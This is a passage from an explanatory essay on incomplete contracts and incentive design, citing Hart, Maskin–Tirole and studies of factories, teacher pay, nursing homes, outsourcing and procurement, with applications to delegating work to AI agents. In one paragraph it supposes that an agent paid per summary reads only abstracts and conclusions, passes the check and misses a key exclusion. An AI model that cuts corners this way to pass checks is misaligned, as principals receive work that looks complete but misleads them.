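| 0.75 | Ideal planner | 0.50 | +1.63 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.75 | Contractor | 2.00 | −0.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | Employee | 0.13 | +0.41 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | Ideal planner | 1.50 | +1.63 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | Contractor | 2.00 | +0.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | Employee | 0.38 | +0.41 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

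The employee is the better choice when each saving destroys three quarters of its value, but the contractor is better on every count, including quality, when each saving destroys a quarter. The two arrangements are equally good when θ is about 0.63.

Renegotiation doesn't prevent the loss in the first case. The contractor's savings are worth 2 and destroy 1.5 of quality, so once the contractor has found them, the two sides together are better off using them. The loss arises because the contractor spends effort of 1 to find savings with a net value of 0.5. It occurs even though the government expects the cuts and bargains for a lower price at the start. The contractor might even prefer to promise restraint, but no court could enforce the promise.

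The comparison also depends on how replaceable the employee is. If the government can use none of the ideas without the employee (λ = 1), the employee's share rises to a half, and the contractor is better only when θ is below a third. If the government can use all of them without the employee, the employee has no reason to try and produces no surplus, so the contractor is better up to θ = 0.875.

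The result also changes if the contractor itself cares about quality, a possibility Hart and colleagues left out of their model. If the contractor counted half of the destroyed quality as its own loss, its cost-cutting effort at θ = 0.75 would fall from 1 to 0.39 and the surplus would rise from 0.25 to 0.67, more than the employee achieves.

Competition can do the same job if the people who use the service can judge its quality. A private school that replaced its teachers with cheaper aides could lose pupils, and would have to weigh that loss against the savings. Hart and colleagues find that in the extreme case, where customers see quality perfectly and many suppliers compete, private supply matches what an ideal planner would provide. Prisoners can't switch providers, so this kind of competition doesn't protect them.

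### How this differs from effort diversion

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding one task can hurt another because both draw on the same time and energy. Hart and colleagues included this competition between tasks in an earlier version of their model, then dropped it for simplicity. In the published version, working on cost cuts doesn't make it harder to work on quality. The contractor puts more effort than the employee into cutting costs, and at least as much into quality. Quality falls because some of the cost cuts damage it without breaching the contract.

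The insulation brief gives agents many such chances to save effort. An agent paid a fixed price per summary might read only the abstract and conclusion of each study. Its summaries would be accurate as far as they went and would pass the check, but the agent would miss a line on page 14 of one study explaining that the researchers excluded rented flats. The agent has put less effort into the rewarded task, rather than moving effort to a better-rewarded one. This is still a problem of incentives, since an agent that cared about the tenants would have read page 14.

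Giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to separate agents can stop one from crowding out the other, but it doesn't protect a quality that the contract cannot name. An agent responsible only for cutting costs would choose the same savings and destroy the same quality. The principal can protect quality by keeping the right to approve changes in how the agent works, but this leads to fewer ideas.

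The department could instead add terms to the contract. For example, it could require agents to read every page, if it had a way to prove that they had. But a new term may have its own loopholes. *Williamson Meets Hart* (Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner, 2008) analyses a seller who may be able to create a different product that still meets the contract's description, and treats that risk as a cost of contracting.

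### Can the parties contract around the gap?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, found a tension in this whole line of work. The models assume that the parties can't describe future events but can calculate how their investments will affect future payoffs. Maskin and Tirole argued that parties who can calculate this can write a contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

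In the simplest case, a seller will supply one unit of a good. The right good will be worth v to the buyer and any other will be worth nothing, but neither side can yet say what the right good will be. They agree that the seller will later describe a good, and that the buyer will either accept it and pay v or refuse it and pay nothing. This gives the seller a full incentive to find the right good, and an upfront payment can divide the gain however the two sides like.

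The department could offer the housing specialist a similar deal, paying a set sum for any finding it chooses to accept. But while a buyer who refuses a widget has to give it back, an official who has read that the studies don't cover tenants can refuse to pay and still use the warning. The specialist is then as exposed as an employee whose ideas the government can use without their help.

In harder cases the parties must also reveal what something is worth or what it costs, and the contract has to give them a reason to be honest. Hart explains the method with the coal mine. Suppose payment depends on the manager's cost, which both sides know but no court can verify. The manager announces a cost of 10. If the plant thinks the true cost is 6, it can challenge the announcement, and the manager pays a large fine to a third party. The manager is then offered the chance to supply coal at 8, halfway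 between the two figures. A manager whose cost was really 10 would refuse because the sale would lose money, so accepting the offer proves that the manager lied. The plant receives the fine if its challenge was right and pays a fine if it was wrong. Fully rational parties foresee this, so the manager tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

Maskin and Tirole showed that the approach works under fairly general conditions, but they also showed where it fails. Suppose that careful work turns a widget blue, careless work turns it red, and nobody cares about the colour. Parties who foresaw this would pay for blue, but parties who didn't can't bring the colour into the contract later, because it doesn't affect anyone's payoff and so nobody has a reason to report it truthfully. Evidence of effort therefore has to be describable in advance, which matters for AI work because many checks on it rely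 on such by-products.

Renegotiation is another weakness, because two parties about to pay a fine to an outsider would both rather cancel the contract and share the money. Maskin and Tirole replied that rational parties could register the contract publicly and penalise anyone who wrote a second one. They said parties who disliked risk could instead replace the payment to the outsider with a lottery. Hart and Moore responded in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which contracts stay incomplete. Hart later said that the model assumes the parties are indifferent to risk, can't use third parties and can always renegotiate, and that he was not comfortable with those assumptions.

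Hart relied more on what people actually do. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of no contract that used such a mechanism, and he concluded that the parties are not fully rational. Laboratory experiments support him up to a point. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a mechanism of this kind and found that people often failed to report honestly, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, traced the problem to the fines, which led people to retaliate against legitimate challenges. They then designed a mechanism that took this into account and achieved high rates of truth-telling. The gap may therefore be narrower than Hart supposed,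 at least in a laboratory.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Maskin and Tirole did not recommend their mechanisms for practical use, and they concluded that economists need a theory of limited rationality to explain why contracts are so simple. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) called the literature's findings on ownership valuable and disputed only some of its foundations. The model of the contractor and the employee remains useful to a principal whose contract has gaps, whichever explanation of those gaps is right.

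### Withholding quality out of resentment

Hart and Moore later built a theory without full rationality, in which people give less than their best when they feel badly treated. Suppose a product is worth 20 to the buyer and usually costs the seller 10 to make, but occasionally costs 16. A contract that lets the buyer pick any price from 10 to 16 ensures that they can always trade. When the cost is 10, however, the buyer picks 10, and the seller resents not getting 16. If the seller withholds quality worth half that difference, the buyer loses 3. A fixed price of 10 causes no resentment because the seller agreed to it when other sellers were competing for the contract, but it prevents trade when the cost is 16. If the high cost occurs one time in ten, the buyer gets 9 on average from the fixed price and 6.7 from the flexible one.

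Hart tested this with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder in an experiment where withholding quality cost the seller a little and the buyer a lot. Sellers who cared only about money would never have withheld it. Sellers often did so under flexible contracts when their costs were low, but rarely under fixed prices. Buyers also earned more under fixed prices. So the quality that a contract can't name depends partly on how much discretion the contract gives the other side and how that side uses it.

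### When one contract becomes many

A principal who splits a task replaces one incomplete contract with several. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, modeled this choice but called the model very preliminary. In his model, a government needs a prison built and run, and can sign one contract for both stages or a separate contract for each. The builder can make two kinds of investment. A better, airier building improves the service and makes the prison cheaper to run. An electric fence also makes the prison cheaper to run, because it needs fewer guards, but the fence lowers quality.

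With separate contracts, the builder is paid for a building and has no stake in what happens afterwards, so it makes neither investment. With one contract, the builder also bears the running costs, so it makes both.

Suppose, for example, that investing i in the building raises quality by 2√i and cuts running costs by 2√i. Investing e in the fence saves 2√e but lowers quality by the same amount. The ideal is i = 4 and no fence. The surplus depends on which stage the government can specify in advance.

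| What the government can specify | Separate contracts | One contract |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0 | 2 |
| The building | 4 | 3 |
| The service | 0 | 3 |

Splitting the work is better when the first piece is easy to specify, because it removes the reason to make harmful savings across the two stages, but worse when the first piece is hard to specify, because whoever does it has no reason to consider the second. Hart guessed that prisons and schools belong to the first group and that hospitals may belong to the second.

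Both effects could appear in the insulation brief. Suppose one agent finds the studies and another summarises them. The first has no reason to note which studies cover tenants, although doing so would take a few seconds and save the second an hour. If one agent did both jobs, it would make the note. But it would also have a reason to pick studies that are easy to summarise.

More pieces also mean more places where they have to fit together. Four pieces form six pairs, and twenty form 190. The pieces in most pairs don't affect each other, but the principal has to work out in advance which ones do and write terms for them. A missing term is easy to overlook because each contract can look complete on its own.

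Splitting the work also spreads decisions that no term covers across more agents. Suppose the department realises halfway through that the brief must cover tenants. The first agent would have to search again, the second would have to revise its summaries, and a third would have to divide the costs between landlords and tenants, but none of their contracts requires this. An employee in charge of the whole brief would need one instruction, and a single contractor one renegotiation. With separate contracts, the department has to renegotiate with each agent, and any of them can hold out for more money. But it can also drop one poor agent without losing the rest, much as an owner can dismiss one worker.

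In a chain of subcontracts, the harm can also fall on someone other than the direct client. Suppose A hires B and B hires C. If C saves money by sacrificing some quality of the work, B may pay less while A bears the loss. B then has little reason to object unless its contract with A names that quality. Tomašev and colleagues would have A check whether B verified C's work, but that only helps with faults that B's check could detect.

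Maskin and Tirole left open whether their solution extends to several uncoordinated contracts. Hart describes a theory he developed with Holmström about two firms that want to adopt the same technological platform. If the firms stay separate, they lose some of the benefit because they can't write down every detail of how to coordinate. If they merge, a single boss can require them to coordinate but doesn't fully consider the burden on the workers. An integrator with a boss's authority over the insulation brief could order the second search, and would have to judge whether it was worth the trouble to the agents who carried it out.

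## Did quality fall when people were paid by a measure or services were contracted out?

Both theories allow for good outcomes, if the tasks don't compete or if a contractor's cost cuts do little damage. The most direct evidence on how often quality falls in practice comes from studies that measured an unrewarded part of the job.

### Paying for output when nobody traces the defects

Such studies are difficult because people may take care over unrewarded work if they know that someone is looking at it. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in an experiment with 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China, that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The workers packed products, wedged parts into clock modules or twined metal threads. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and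 kept no record of who had made them, so careless workers ran almost no risk. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every unit and knew who had made it.

A session typically lasted three days. After a first round with no changes, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, while the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups swapped in the next round. The target averaged 24% above normal output. In one session the bonus averaged 25 yuan a day, on top of a normal daily wage of 60 to 65 yuan.

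Workers produced 16% more per hour with the bonus than with the encouraging letter, and their defect rate was 72% higher. Defects were rare, so the second figure needs some care. On average, workers made 1.2% of all possible mistakes in the letter round and 1.6% in the bonus round, a difference of only a third, which is on the edge of statistical significance. The 72% comes from an analysis that measures the proportional change in each worker's defects between rounds, so going from almost none to a few counts as a very large change. Output net of defects still rose, so the factories may well have gained from the bonus, unless a faulty alarm costs them far more than a good one earns.

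The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9%, with no detectable rise in defects after adjusting for differences between workers. So the workers could speed up a little without making more mistakes, but the bonus gave them a reason to speed up further and let mistakes through.

The averages also combine factories with very different results. Among workers who normally earned a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by 97%. Among workers who already earned a piece rate, output rose by less than 4% and defects did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues reported the same contrast when they published the study in 2018.

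The experiment doesn't show that piece rates protect quality. In the researchers' model, which follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's, a piece rate draws effort away from quality from the first day. The piece-rate workers may therefore already have been taking too little care for the bonus to reduce it much. The experiment can't test this explanation, because the two kinds of factory gave workers different tasks and their normal defect rates aren't comparable.

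### Paying teachers for test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was teachers' pay, which researchers have since tested in randomised trials. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a two-year programme in western Kenya. A Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools, chosen at random from 100. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary and depended on the school's average results in government exams. The charity foresaw that teachers might keep weak pupils away, so it gave every absent pupil a very low score.

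By the second year, the schools with prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula, enough to move the median pupil to about the 59th percentile. About two-thirds of this gain came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam. In most subjects an absent pupil counted as 15 out of 100, while the average mark was 38, so higher turnout could raise a school's score even if pupils had learned nothing more.

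The rest of the gain came from higher marks, which were at least partly due to exam technique. Schools held more preparation sessions, and pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions where they had to write the answer. The charity also set its own exams, which did not count toward the prizes. In the second year, when these exams had few multiple-choice questions, the prizes had almost no effect on the results. Teachers still missed about one school day in five. Three quarters of them said they had increased homework, but their pupils' reports showed that they set no more than teachers elsewhere. The gain on the formula was gone the year after the prizes stopped.

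The teachers added some effort aimed narrowly at the formula and left the rest of their work as it was. Nothing the researchers measured got worse, so this was not effort diversion in the strict sense. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate improvement in what pupils learned, and even the difference between the effects on the two sets of exams is not statistically significant.

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a larger trial, with a better result, in 300 rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 of the schools could earn bonuses for improving their pupils' scores in mathematics and language, and the other 100 schools served as a comparison. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher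 in language.

The pupils also did better in subjects where their teachers weren't paid for results, by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies. Drilling doesn't easily explain the gains, because in mathematics and language pupils improved about as much on new questions as on questions from earlier tests, and they improved on written answers as well as multiple choice.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman then asked whether the teachers had also put more work into science. After they accounted for each pupil's improvement in mathematics and language, attending a bonus school made almost no further difference to the science score. The most likely explanation is that a child who reads better also learns more from a science lesson. The rewarded work helped the unrewarded work, as in the favourable case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, although here it did so by helping pupils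 learn science rather than by making science easier for the teacher to teach.

In half of the bonus schools, each teacher's bonus depended on the results of that teacher's own pupils, and the gains in those schools lasted as long as the bonuses did. Muralidharan (2011) reported in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under these individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language.

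### Publishing some measures of care

A measure can divert effort even when no payment depends on it directly. In 2002 the US government began publishing selected quality measures for nursing homes, such as the percentage of residents who needed help with daily activities. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no sign that the homes had cut staffing or other inputs to care, so they had probably moved effort from one kind of care to another. They had a commercial reason to, because demand for places had begun to follow the published scores.

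Lu explains what made the test possible in a companion paper on charitable homes, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* Inspectors checked every home on roughly 190 points, only some of which the new measures covered, and six states began publishing the measures before the others. Lu could therefore compare published with unpublished aspects of care, and early states with late ones, in a sample of 5,434 homes.

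Nonprofit homes shifted their effort toward the published measures as much as for-profit homes did, even though they can't distribute profits and often attract people who care about the residents. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to get worse on the unpublished measures. So people who commission work can't tell from an organisation's legal form whether it cares about the parts that aren't measured. Lu also cautions that overall quality may not have fallen. If the government chose to publish the aspects of care that matter most to residents' health, moving effort toward them may have done more good than harm.

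### Why the results differ

| Setting | Rewarded or published part | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Fujian factories, hourly wage | Output up 29% | Defect rate up 97% |
| Fujian factories, piece rate | Output up 4% | No significant change |
| Kenyan schools | Prize formula up 0.22 SD | Separate exams unchanged |
| Indian schools | Mathematics up 0.27 SD, language up 0.17 SD | Science up 0.11 SD, social studies up 0.18 SD |
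| US nursing homes | Published scores better | Unpublished scores worse |

The pupils in Kenya and India probably did not lose out mainly because their teachers had effort to spare. On any given day a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent, and fewer than half were teaching. Muralidharan and Sundararaman argued beforehand that incentives are safer where people are doing so little to begin with. Suppose, for example, that an hour of good teaching is worth 1 to the pupils and an hour of drilling is worth 0.5. A teacher who used to teach well for two hours a day responds to a bonus with one hour of good teaching and four of drilling. The pupils' benefit rises from 2 to 3, even though the teacher has halved the better kind of work. If the same teacher had been teaching well for four hours, the benefit would have fallen from 4 to 3.

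Teachers in Kenya had plenty of spare effort too, so spare effort can't explain why learning improved more broadly in India. The measures may explain some of the difference. The Kenyan formula paid a school well for getting pupils to take the exam, which in Baker's terms put a wide angle between the measure and what the charity wanted. The Indian tests included conceptual as well as routine questions. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also suggest that in a school system built around exams, preparing pupils for a test may not be very different from teaching them well.

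The size of the group that shared a reward may also matter. A Kenyan prize depended on the results of a whole school, which typically had 12 teachers. In India, the gain after two years was 0.28 standard deviations in schools with individual bonuses and 0.15 in schools with a group bonus. Glewwe and colleagues compared their findings with early results from India and could not tell whether the results differed because of such design choices, teachers' training or how the two teams measured learning.

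Much of the drop in quality in the factories probably happened because managers could not see the quality of the work. Hong and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could see. A bonus for quantity did not lower quality there, although, like the later bonus, it did not reward quality. Hong and colleagues also describe a study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor in which an economics journal paid reviewers to meet a deadline. The reviewers got faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

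This matters when a principal can observe a quality but can't write it into a contract. In the insulation brief, the department might not be able to base payment on how relevant each study is. But an agent has less reason to pad the list if it expects an official to read it and remember who compiled it.

In rich countries, a poor test result can have serious consequences for a school. Glewwe and colleagues cite estimates that 4% to 5% of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat, and that some school districts in Virginia put more calories in school lunches on test days. In Kentucky, scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on learning.

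### Outsourcing work that is easy to specify

If the theory of incomplete contracts is right, the results of outsourcing should be worse where quality is harder to write into the contract. In *Outsourcing Public Services*, Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson (2019) checked this by reviewing studies of seven services. They included only studies that made a serious attempt to deal with selection, the problem that places that outsource a service may differ from those that don't.

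The seven services fall into four groups. In the first, a court could enforce the required quality at little cost. In the second, the contract can use only an imperfect measure, such as the punctuality of buses. In the third, quality can be observed but not verified. In the fourth, only the provider knows the quality. The reviewers also ranked the services by difficulty, mostly using surveys of city managers and mayors.

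| Service | Difficulty of contracting | Cost when outsourced | Quality when outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse collection | Very low | Mostly lower | Mostly unchanged |
| Cleaning | Low | Lower | Unchanged in one study, worse in another |
| Road maintenance | Intermediate | Lower | Unchanged where measured |
| Passenger transport | Intermediate | Mostly lower | Few reliable data |
| Job placement | High | Higher or no different | Worse or no different |
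| Prisons | Very high | Not reported | Mixed, on balance worse |
| Residential youth care | Very high | Lower in one study | Worse in one study, no different in another |

Refuse collection is the easiest case, because anyone can see whether the bins are empty. Most of the eight studies found savings, and quality generally did not suffer. An older review by Domberger and Jensen (1997) put the savings from outsourcing public services at around 20%, without a loss of quality. But the savings don't always come from private ownership. In one of the most credible refuse studies, by Szymanski and Wilkins (1993), costs fell just as much when the council's own workers won the contract in open competition. Gradus and colleagues (2018) found that towns saved even more by cooperating with each other than by hiring a private firm.

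Road maintenance in Denmark looks similar. Spending fell by about 0.2% for each 1% increase in private involvement, with no visible loss of quality, but the two studies had quality data for only some of their observations.

The evidence on quality in hospital cleaning is mixed. Andersson and colleagues count cleaning among the services that a contract can specify almost perfectly, because an inspector can see whether a floor is clean. All four studies they include found lower costs under contracting out. One of the two with data on quality, by Domberger and colleagues (1995), found no decline. But Toffolutti and colleagues (2017) found more infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in English hospitals that had outsourced their cleaning.

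An inspector can confirm that a ward looks clean, but a hospital also wants its cleaners to prevent infections, which is much harder to put in a contract. A cleaner with less time per bed might leave the floor spotless but skip the door handles. So a cleaning contract that would be adequate for an office building can leave out a quality that matters in a hospital. But the study does not prove that outsourcing caused the infections, because its method did not control for lasting differences between hospitals. Those that outsourced may already have had more infections for other reasons.

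### Outsourcing work that is hard to specify

The best evidence on a difficult service comes from job placement, because five studies randomly assigned unemployed people to a public or private agency. None found that private agencies placed more people overall. In Denmark, private agencies gave highly educated job-seekers earlier and more intensive help than the public service, but this cost more and did not significantly change how many found jobs. Two Swedish studies also found no general difference, and in Germany the public service had a moderate advantage that faded over time.

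The gap was widest in France, where intensive counselling had twice as much effect when the public service provided it. Behaghel and colleagues (2014) attribute this to the contract, which paid private agencies a relatively large sum for each person they enrolled. This made it profitable to enrol many people and concentrate on those who were easy to place. Enrolment may have been attractive as a basis for payment because a principal can check it with almost no effort.

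Hart and colleagues thought the case against private prisons was plausible in theory. The evidence tends to support it but is much weaker than the evidence on job placement. Andersson and colleagues found five studies, all American, and judged none of them methodologically strong. In Oklahoma and Minnesota, former inmates of private prisons were more likely to reoffend. In Florida, one study found no difference, and another found that women from private prisons reoffended less but found no difference among men. People who left a private centre in Colorado returned to prison about as often as others, but more often for a new crime. None of the studies reports costs, so they can't show whether the government saved enough to justify any loss of quality.

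A private firm can also run a prison without having final authority over it. In Brazil, several states pay companies a fixed sum to provide internal guards, meals, medical care and education, while a state-appointed warden supervises them. Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, in *Private Operation with Public Supervision*, compared 13 publicly and privately operated prisons in the state of Paraná between 2001 and 2006. The privately operated ones cost less and also did better on order, security and services to inmates. This fits the theory quite well, because the warden keeps some of the residual control rights that a contractor would otherwise use to cut quality.

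The arrangement depends on the warden's honesty, since the company could share its savings with a warden who ignores poor service. Cabral and colleagues argue that the fear of losing the job can be enough to deter wardens from doing this. Suppose a warden values next month's income at 95% of this month's, has no other income, and has a one-in-ten chance of being dismissed in any month he or she takes a bribe. The warden would then refuse any monthly bribe smaller than 1.9 months' wages. If the chance of dismissal were one in a hundred, a monthly bribe of a fifth of a month's wages would be enough. So a supervisor protects quality only if someone else is likely to find out when it falls.

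Youth care comes last on the list because the provider knows far more than the government about what the residents need and receive. In the more credible of the two studies, Bayer and Pozen (2005) found that private juvenile facilities in Florida cost less, but more of their former residents reoffended. They concluded that the for-profit facilities gave less value for money.

In health and care more widely, governments often rely on inspections to make up for what a contract leaves out. Since 2008 the US government has given nursing homes a rating of one to five stars, which depends heavily on the faults that inspectors find, as Lu (2023) told a Senate committee. But Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that around an inspection homes bring in more and better staff, admit fewer new residents and temporarily send more residents away. Nearly all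 of these changes end as soon as the inspection does. A check at one moment can therefore draw effort from other times of the year as well as from other tasks. The ratings still predict which homes are better than others, though they probably overstate how good each one normally is.

### What else changes with the contract

The seven services follow the order that the theory predicts, but few studies compared quality directly. Costs fit the theory less well. The model by Hart and colleagues predicts lower costs with a contractor in every case, yet some of the job placement experiments found higher ones, and a study of school transport in Minnesota found that districts with their own buses spent 20% less. These results may not contradict the model, because most studies compare the price a government pays a contractor with the government's own costs, and a contractor with low costs can still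 charge a high price.

Private ownership also usually comes with competition, because governments rarely give a private firm a contract without a tender and rarely make public departments compete with each other. Most studies therefore compare a private firm that had to win its contract with a public department that faced no rival. The refuse study by Szymanski and Wilkins separates ownership from competition, and it suggests that competition can produce the savings by itself. Savings may also shrink over time, since the first tender removes the easiest waste. Later studies generally find smaller benefits than studies from the 1970s and 1980s.

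Budgets can change at the same time. A hospital that outsources its cleaning to save money may also buy fewer hours of cleaning. If infections then rise, the cause could be the reduced hours, which would have done the same harm with the hospital's own cleaners. The comparisons in the review don't separate the two effects. To do that, researchers would need hospitals that made the same cuts without outsourcing.

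Selection effects can make contractors look better than they are, because well-run firms are more likely to win tenders and private providers may end up with easier clients. Andersson and colleagues noticed that outsourced job placement did worse in the randomised experiments, where providers could not choose their clients, and they suspect that other studies overstate how well private provision works.

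Missing data probably also conceal some losses of quality. Several studies have no information on quality, particularly for services where a contractor could most easily cut it. Where data exist, they may come from the indicators in the contract, which are where a loss is least likely to appear. For example, a study of hospital cleaning that relied on floor inspections would have missed the infections.

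Finally, hardly any of this research varies how finely the principal divides the work. A council that hires one firm to empty all its bins hands over the whole job, and the workers in Fujian did the same small task with and without a bonus. The French placement contract comes closest to decomposition because it attached a payment to one easily checked step. But Behaghel and colleagues compared private agencies with the public service. They did not compare a contract that paid for many separate steps with one that paid for few.

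## What do procurement and software contracts show?

Contracts for buildings and computer systems come closer to providing a test of splitting up work than councils' contracts for refuse collection. Buyers must decide how precisely to describe the work, how to pay for it and how many firms to hire, and they often discover halfway through that they described the wrong thing.

### Fixed price or cost-plus

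The contractor in Hart and colleagues' model works for a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves. The model leaves out cost-plus contracts, in which the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so the contractor has little reason to economise. Bajari and Tadelis compared fixed-price and cost-plus contracts in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), with the private construction industry in mind.

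In their model, the buyer also decides how complete a design to pay for before work starts. Gaps in the design do the most harm under a fixed-price contract. If the buyer wants something the drawings don't show, the two sides have to negotiate a new price, which exposes the buyer to hold-up. Under a cost-plus contract, the contractor can do the extra work and bill for it. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that buyers should prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects.

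Suppose a job costs 100 under a fixed price and 110 under cost-plus, because the contractor is less careful with money. If the buyer starts from a rough sketch, four changes will come up. Each costs 10 in haggling and delay under a fixed price, but 2 under cost-plus. A full design prevents all four changes, and costs 5 for a simple job and 30 for a complex one.

| Arrangement | Simple job | Complex job |
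|---|---|---|
| Full design, fixed price | 105 | 130 |
| Full design, cost-plus | 115 | 140 |
| Rough sketch, fixed price | 140 | 140 |
| Rough sketch, cost-plus | 118 | 118 |

The simple job is cheapest with a full design and a fixed-price contract, and the complex job is cheapest with a rough sketch and a cost-plus contract. Contract-first decomposition belongs in the top row, since the principal must specify the evidence of completion before any work starts. For a complex task, the principal must either pay for extensive specification or specify too little and end up in the third row.

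Contractors seem to plan for renegotiation when they bid. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2004) studied highway repair, where agencies award the contract to the lowest bidder and then frequently change it. They found that the cost of renegotiation was an important influence on bids. So a buyer may start paying for gaps in a contract before anyone has discovered them.

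### When the supplier wants the next contract

A supplier that hopes for more work has a reason to do well even on points the contract doesn't cover. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, looked for signs of this in 230 projects by 125 firms in India's customised software industry, where each program is written for one client and is hard to describe in advance. They found that both the original contracts and the results of later renegotiation varied with characteristics of the firm that plausibly reflect its reputation, even after they accounted for other differences between projects, clients and firms.

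Two firms could therefore get different terms for writing the same program. In theory, a new seller may have to take a loss at first to establish a relationship, as Olken notes in *Firms/Contracts Lecture 1*, and its contracts then change as the relationship develops. For example, a young firm might agree to pay the full cost of an overrun, while an established firm would split it with the client.

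The study shows that clients and firms in this industry relied on more than the written specification. It doesn't show that firms with a better reputation wrote better software, because it concerns only the terms that firms obtained. Characteristics that suggest a good reputation may also correlate with skill.

### Scoring suppliers on their past work

A buyer can also give contractors a numerical score for reputation. Acea, an electricity and water utility with about 1.6 million customers around Rome, did so after fatal accidents on its electrical works. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) tracks the results over ten years.

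From October 2007, Acea's engineers visited work sites with tablet computers and marked 136 items as pass, fail or impossible to inspect. The items included materials, machinery, safety precautions and the legal status of the workers. Acea's contracts had always included penalties, but Acea never enforced them because the Italian courts were so inefficient. So although these qualities were easy to describe, Acea could not in practice secure them by contract.

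Acea got around the courts by making a supplier's record count toward its next contract. Each supplier received an index between 0 and 1, based on the share of items it had passed in the previous 12 months, with more weight on some items than on others. Acea then awarded contracts to the bidder with the highest score:

score = 0.75 × discount + 0.25 × index

The discount is how far the bid falls below Acea's maximum price. A supplier with an index of 0.9 and a discount of 20% would tie with one that had an index of 0.6 and a discount of 30%.

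Suppliers passed about 25% of the items inspected until December 2007, when Acea first told them the purpose of the audits. Compliance rose above 80% before Acea held the first auction under the new formula in 2010, and then settled at about 90%. Suppliers improved most on the items with the most weight in the index, which had been among those they were most likely to fail. This suggests they were responding to the formula, but they also improved on the other items.

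Andreyanov and colleagues then used the regulator's data on power cuts, which did not count toward the index, to check whether suppliers had neglected what it left out. Compared with customers of other Italian utilities, Acea's customers had fewer and shorter blackouts after the announcement. Planned power cuts became more common, probably because of extra maintenance. Acea had left its water service out of the scheme, and leakage there did not improve relative to other utilities.

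So the benefits went beyond the scored items. This is only partial evidence against effort diversion, because the purpose of using good joints and cables is to avoid blackouts, so the two don't compete for effort. In Baker's terms, the angle between the measure and the buyer's purpose was probably small, since Acea had tried to list every relevant feature of the work. A stricter test would need some part of the job that the list omitted and that had no effect on the power supply. Something else may also have changed in Acea's electricity business at the same time.

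The improvement cost Acea virtually nothing. Suppliers at first increased their discounts by 6% to 7% of the maximum price, apparently because only a firm with a contract could be audited and build up its index. Discounts then fell back to about their earlier level. The researchers estimated the annual benefit at €6.6 million from fewer blackouts and €3.5 million to €5.3 million from better safety. According to their model, the improvement cost so little partly because the formula made low-cost firms compete harder against high-quality firms, which cut the winners' profits by about 12%.

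Suppliers complained, and the formula's legality was in doubt. Acea dropped it in 2011 and went back to choosing suppliers on price, but its inspectors kept up the audits and could now suspend work if they found major problems. Compliance stayed at about 90%. The formula may have started the improvement, but something else must have helped sustain it.

The scheme gave Acea's staff more influence over who won contracts, which created an opportunity for bribery. Each week, Acea therefore randomly selected the sites to inspect and the three engineers who would visit. Kang and Miller (2015) describe the same tension in their study of why governments restrict bidding. A restriction can save administrative costs or lower the expected price, but can also help officials pick a favoured contractor. US law generally requires agencies to consider past performance in larger negotiated purchases, according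 to the Congressional Research Service report *Evaluating the "Past Performance" of Federal Contractors*.

### Splitting up software services

Acea's suppliers did physical work that an engineer could inspect. The nearest human counterpart to splitting up AI work is companies dividing up their computing and buying parts of it from outside. *Multitask Agency, Modular Architecture, and Task Disaggregation in SaaS* (Susarla, Barua and Whinston, 2010) studies this by applying multitask theory to *software as a service*, in which a provider runs the software and the client pays for continuous use of it.

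Some of these services are easy to check. A client can measure how often a payroll system is available and how quickly it responds. Business analytics is much harder to check. Suppose a retailer hires a provider to forecast demand from its sales records. The provider needs to know that a jump in umbrella sales came from a promotion rather than the weather, and the retailer needs to understand what the forecast assumes. If the forecast is poor, the cause may be careless modelling by the provider or something the retailer forgot to mention.

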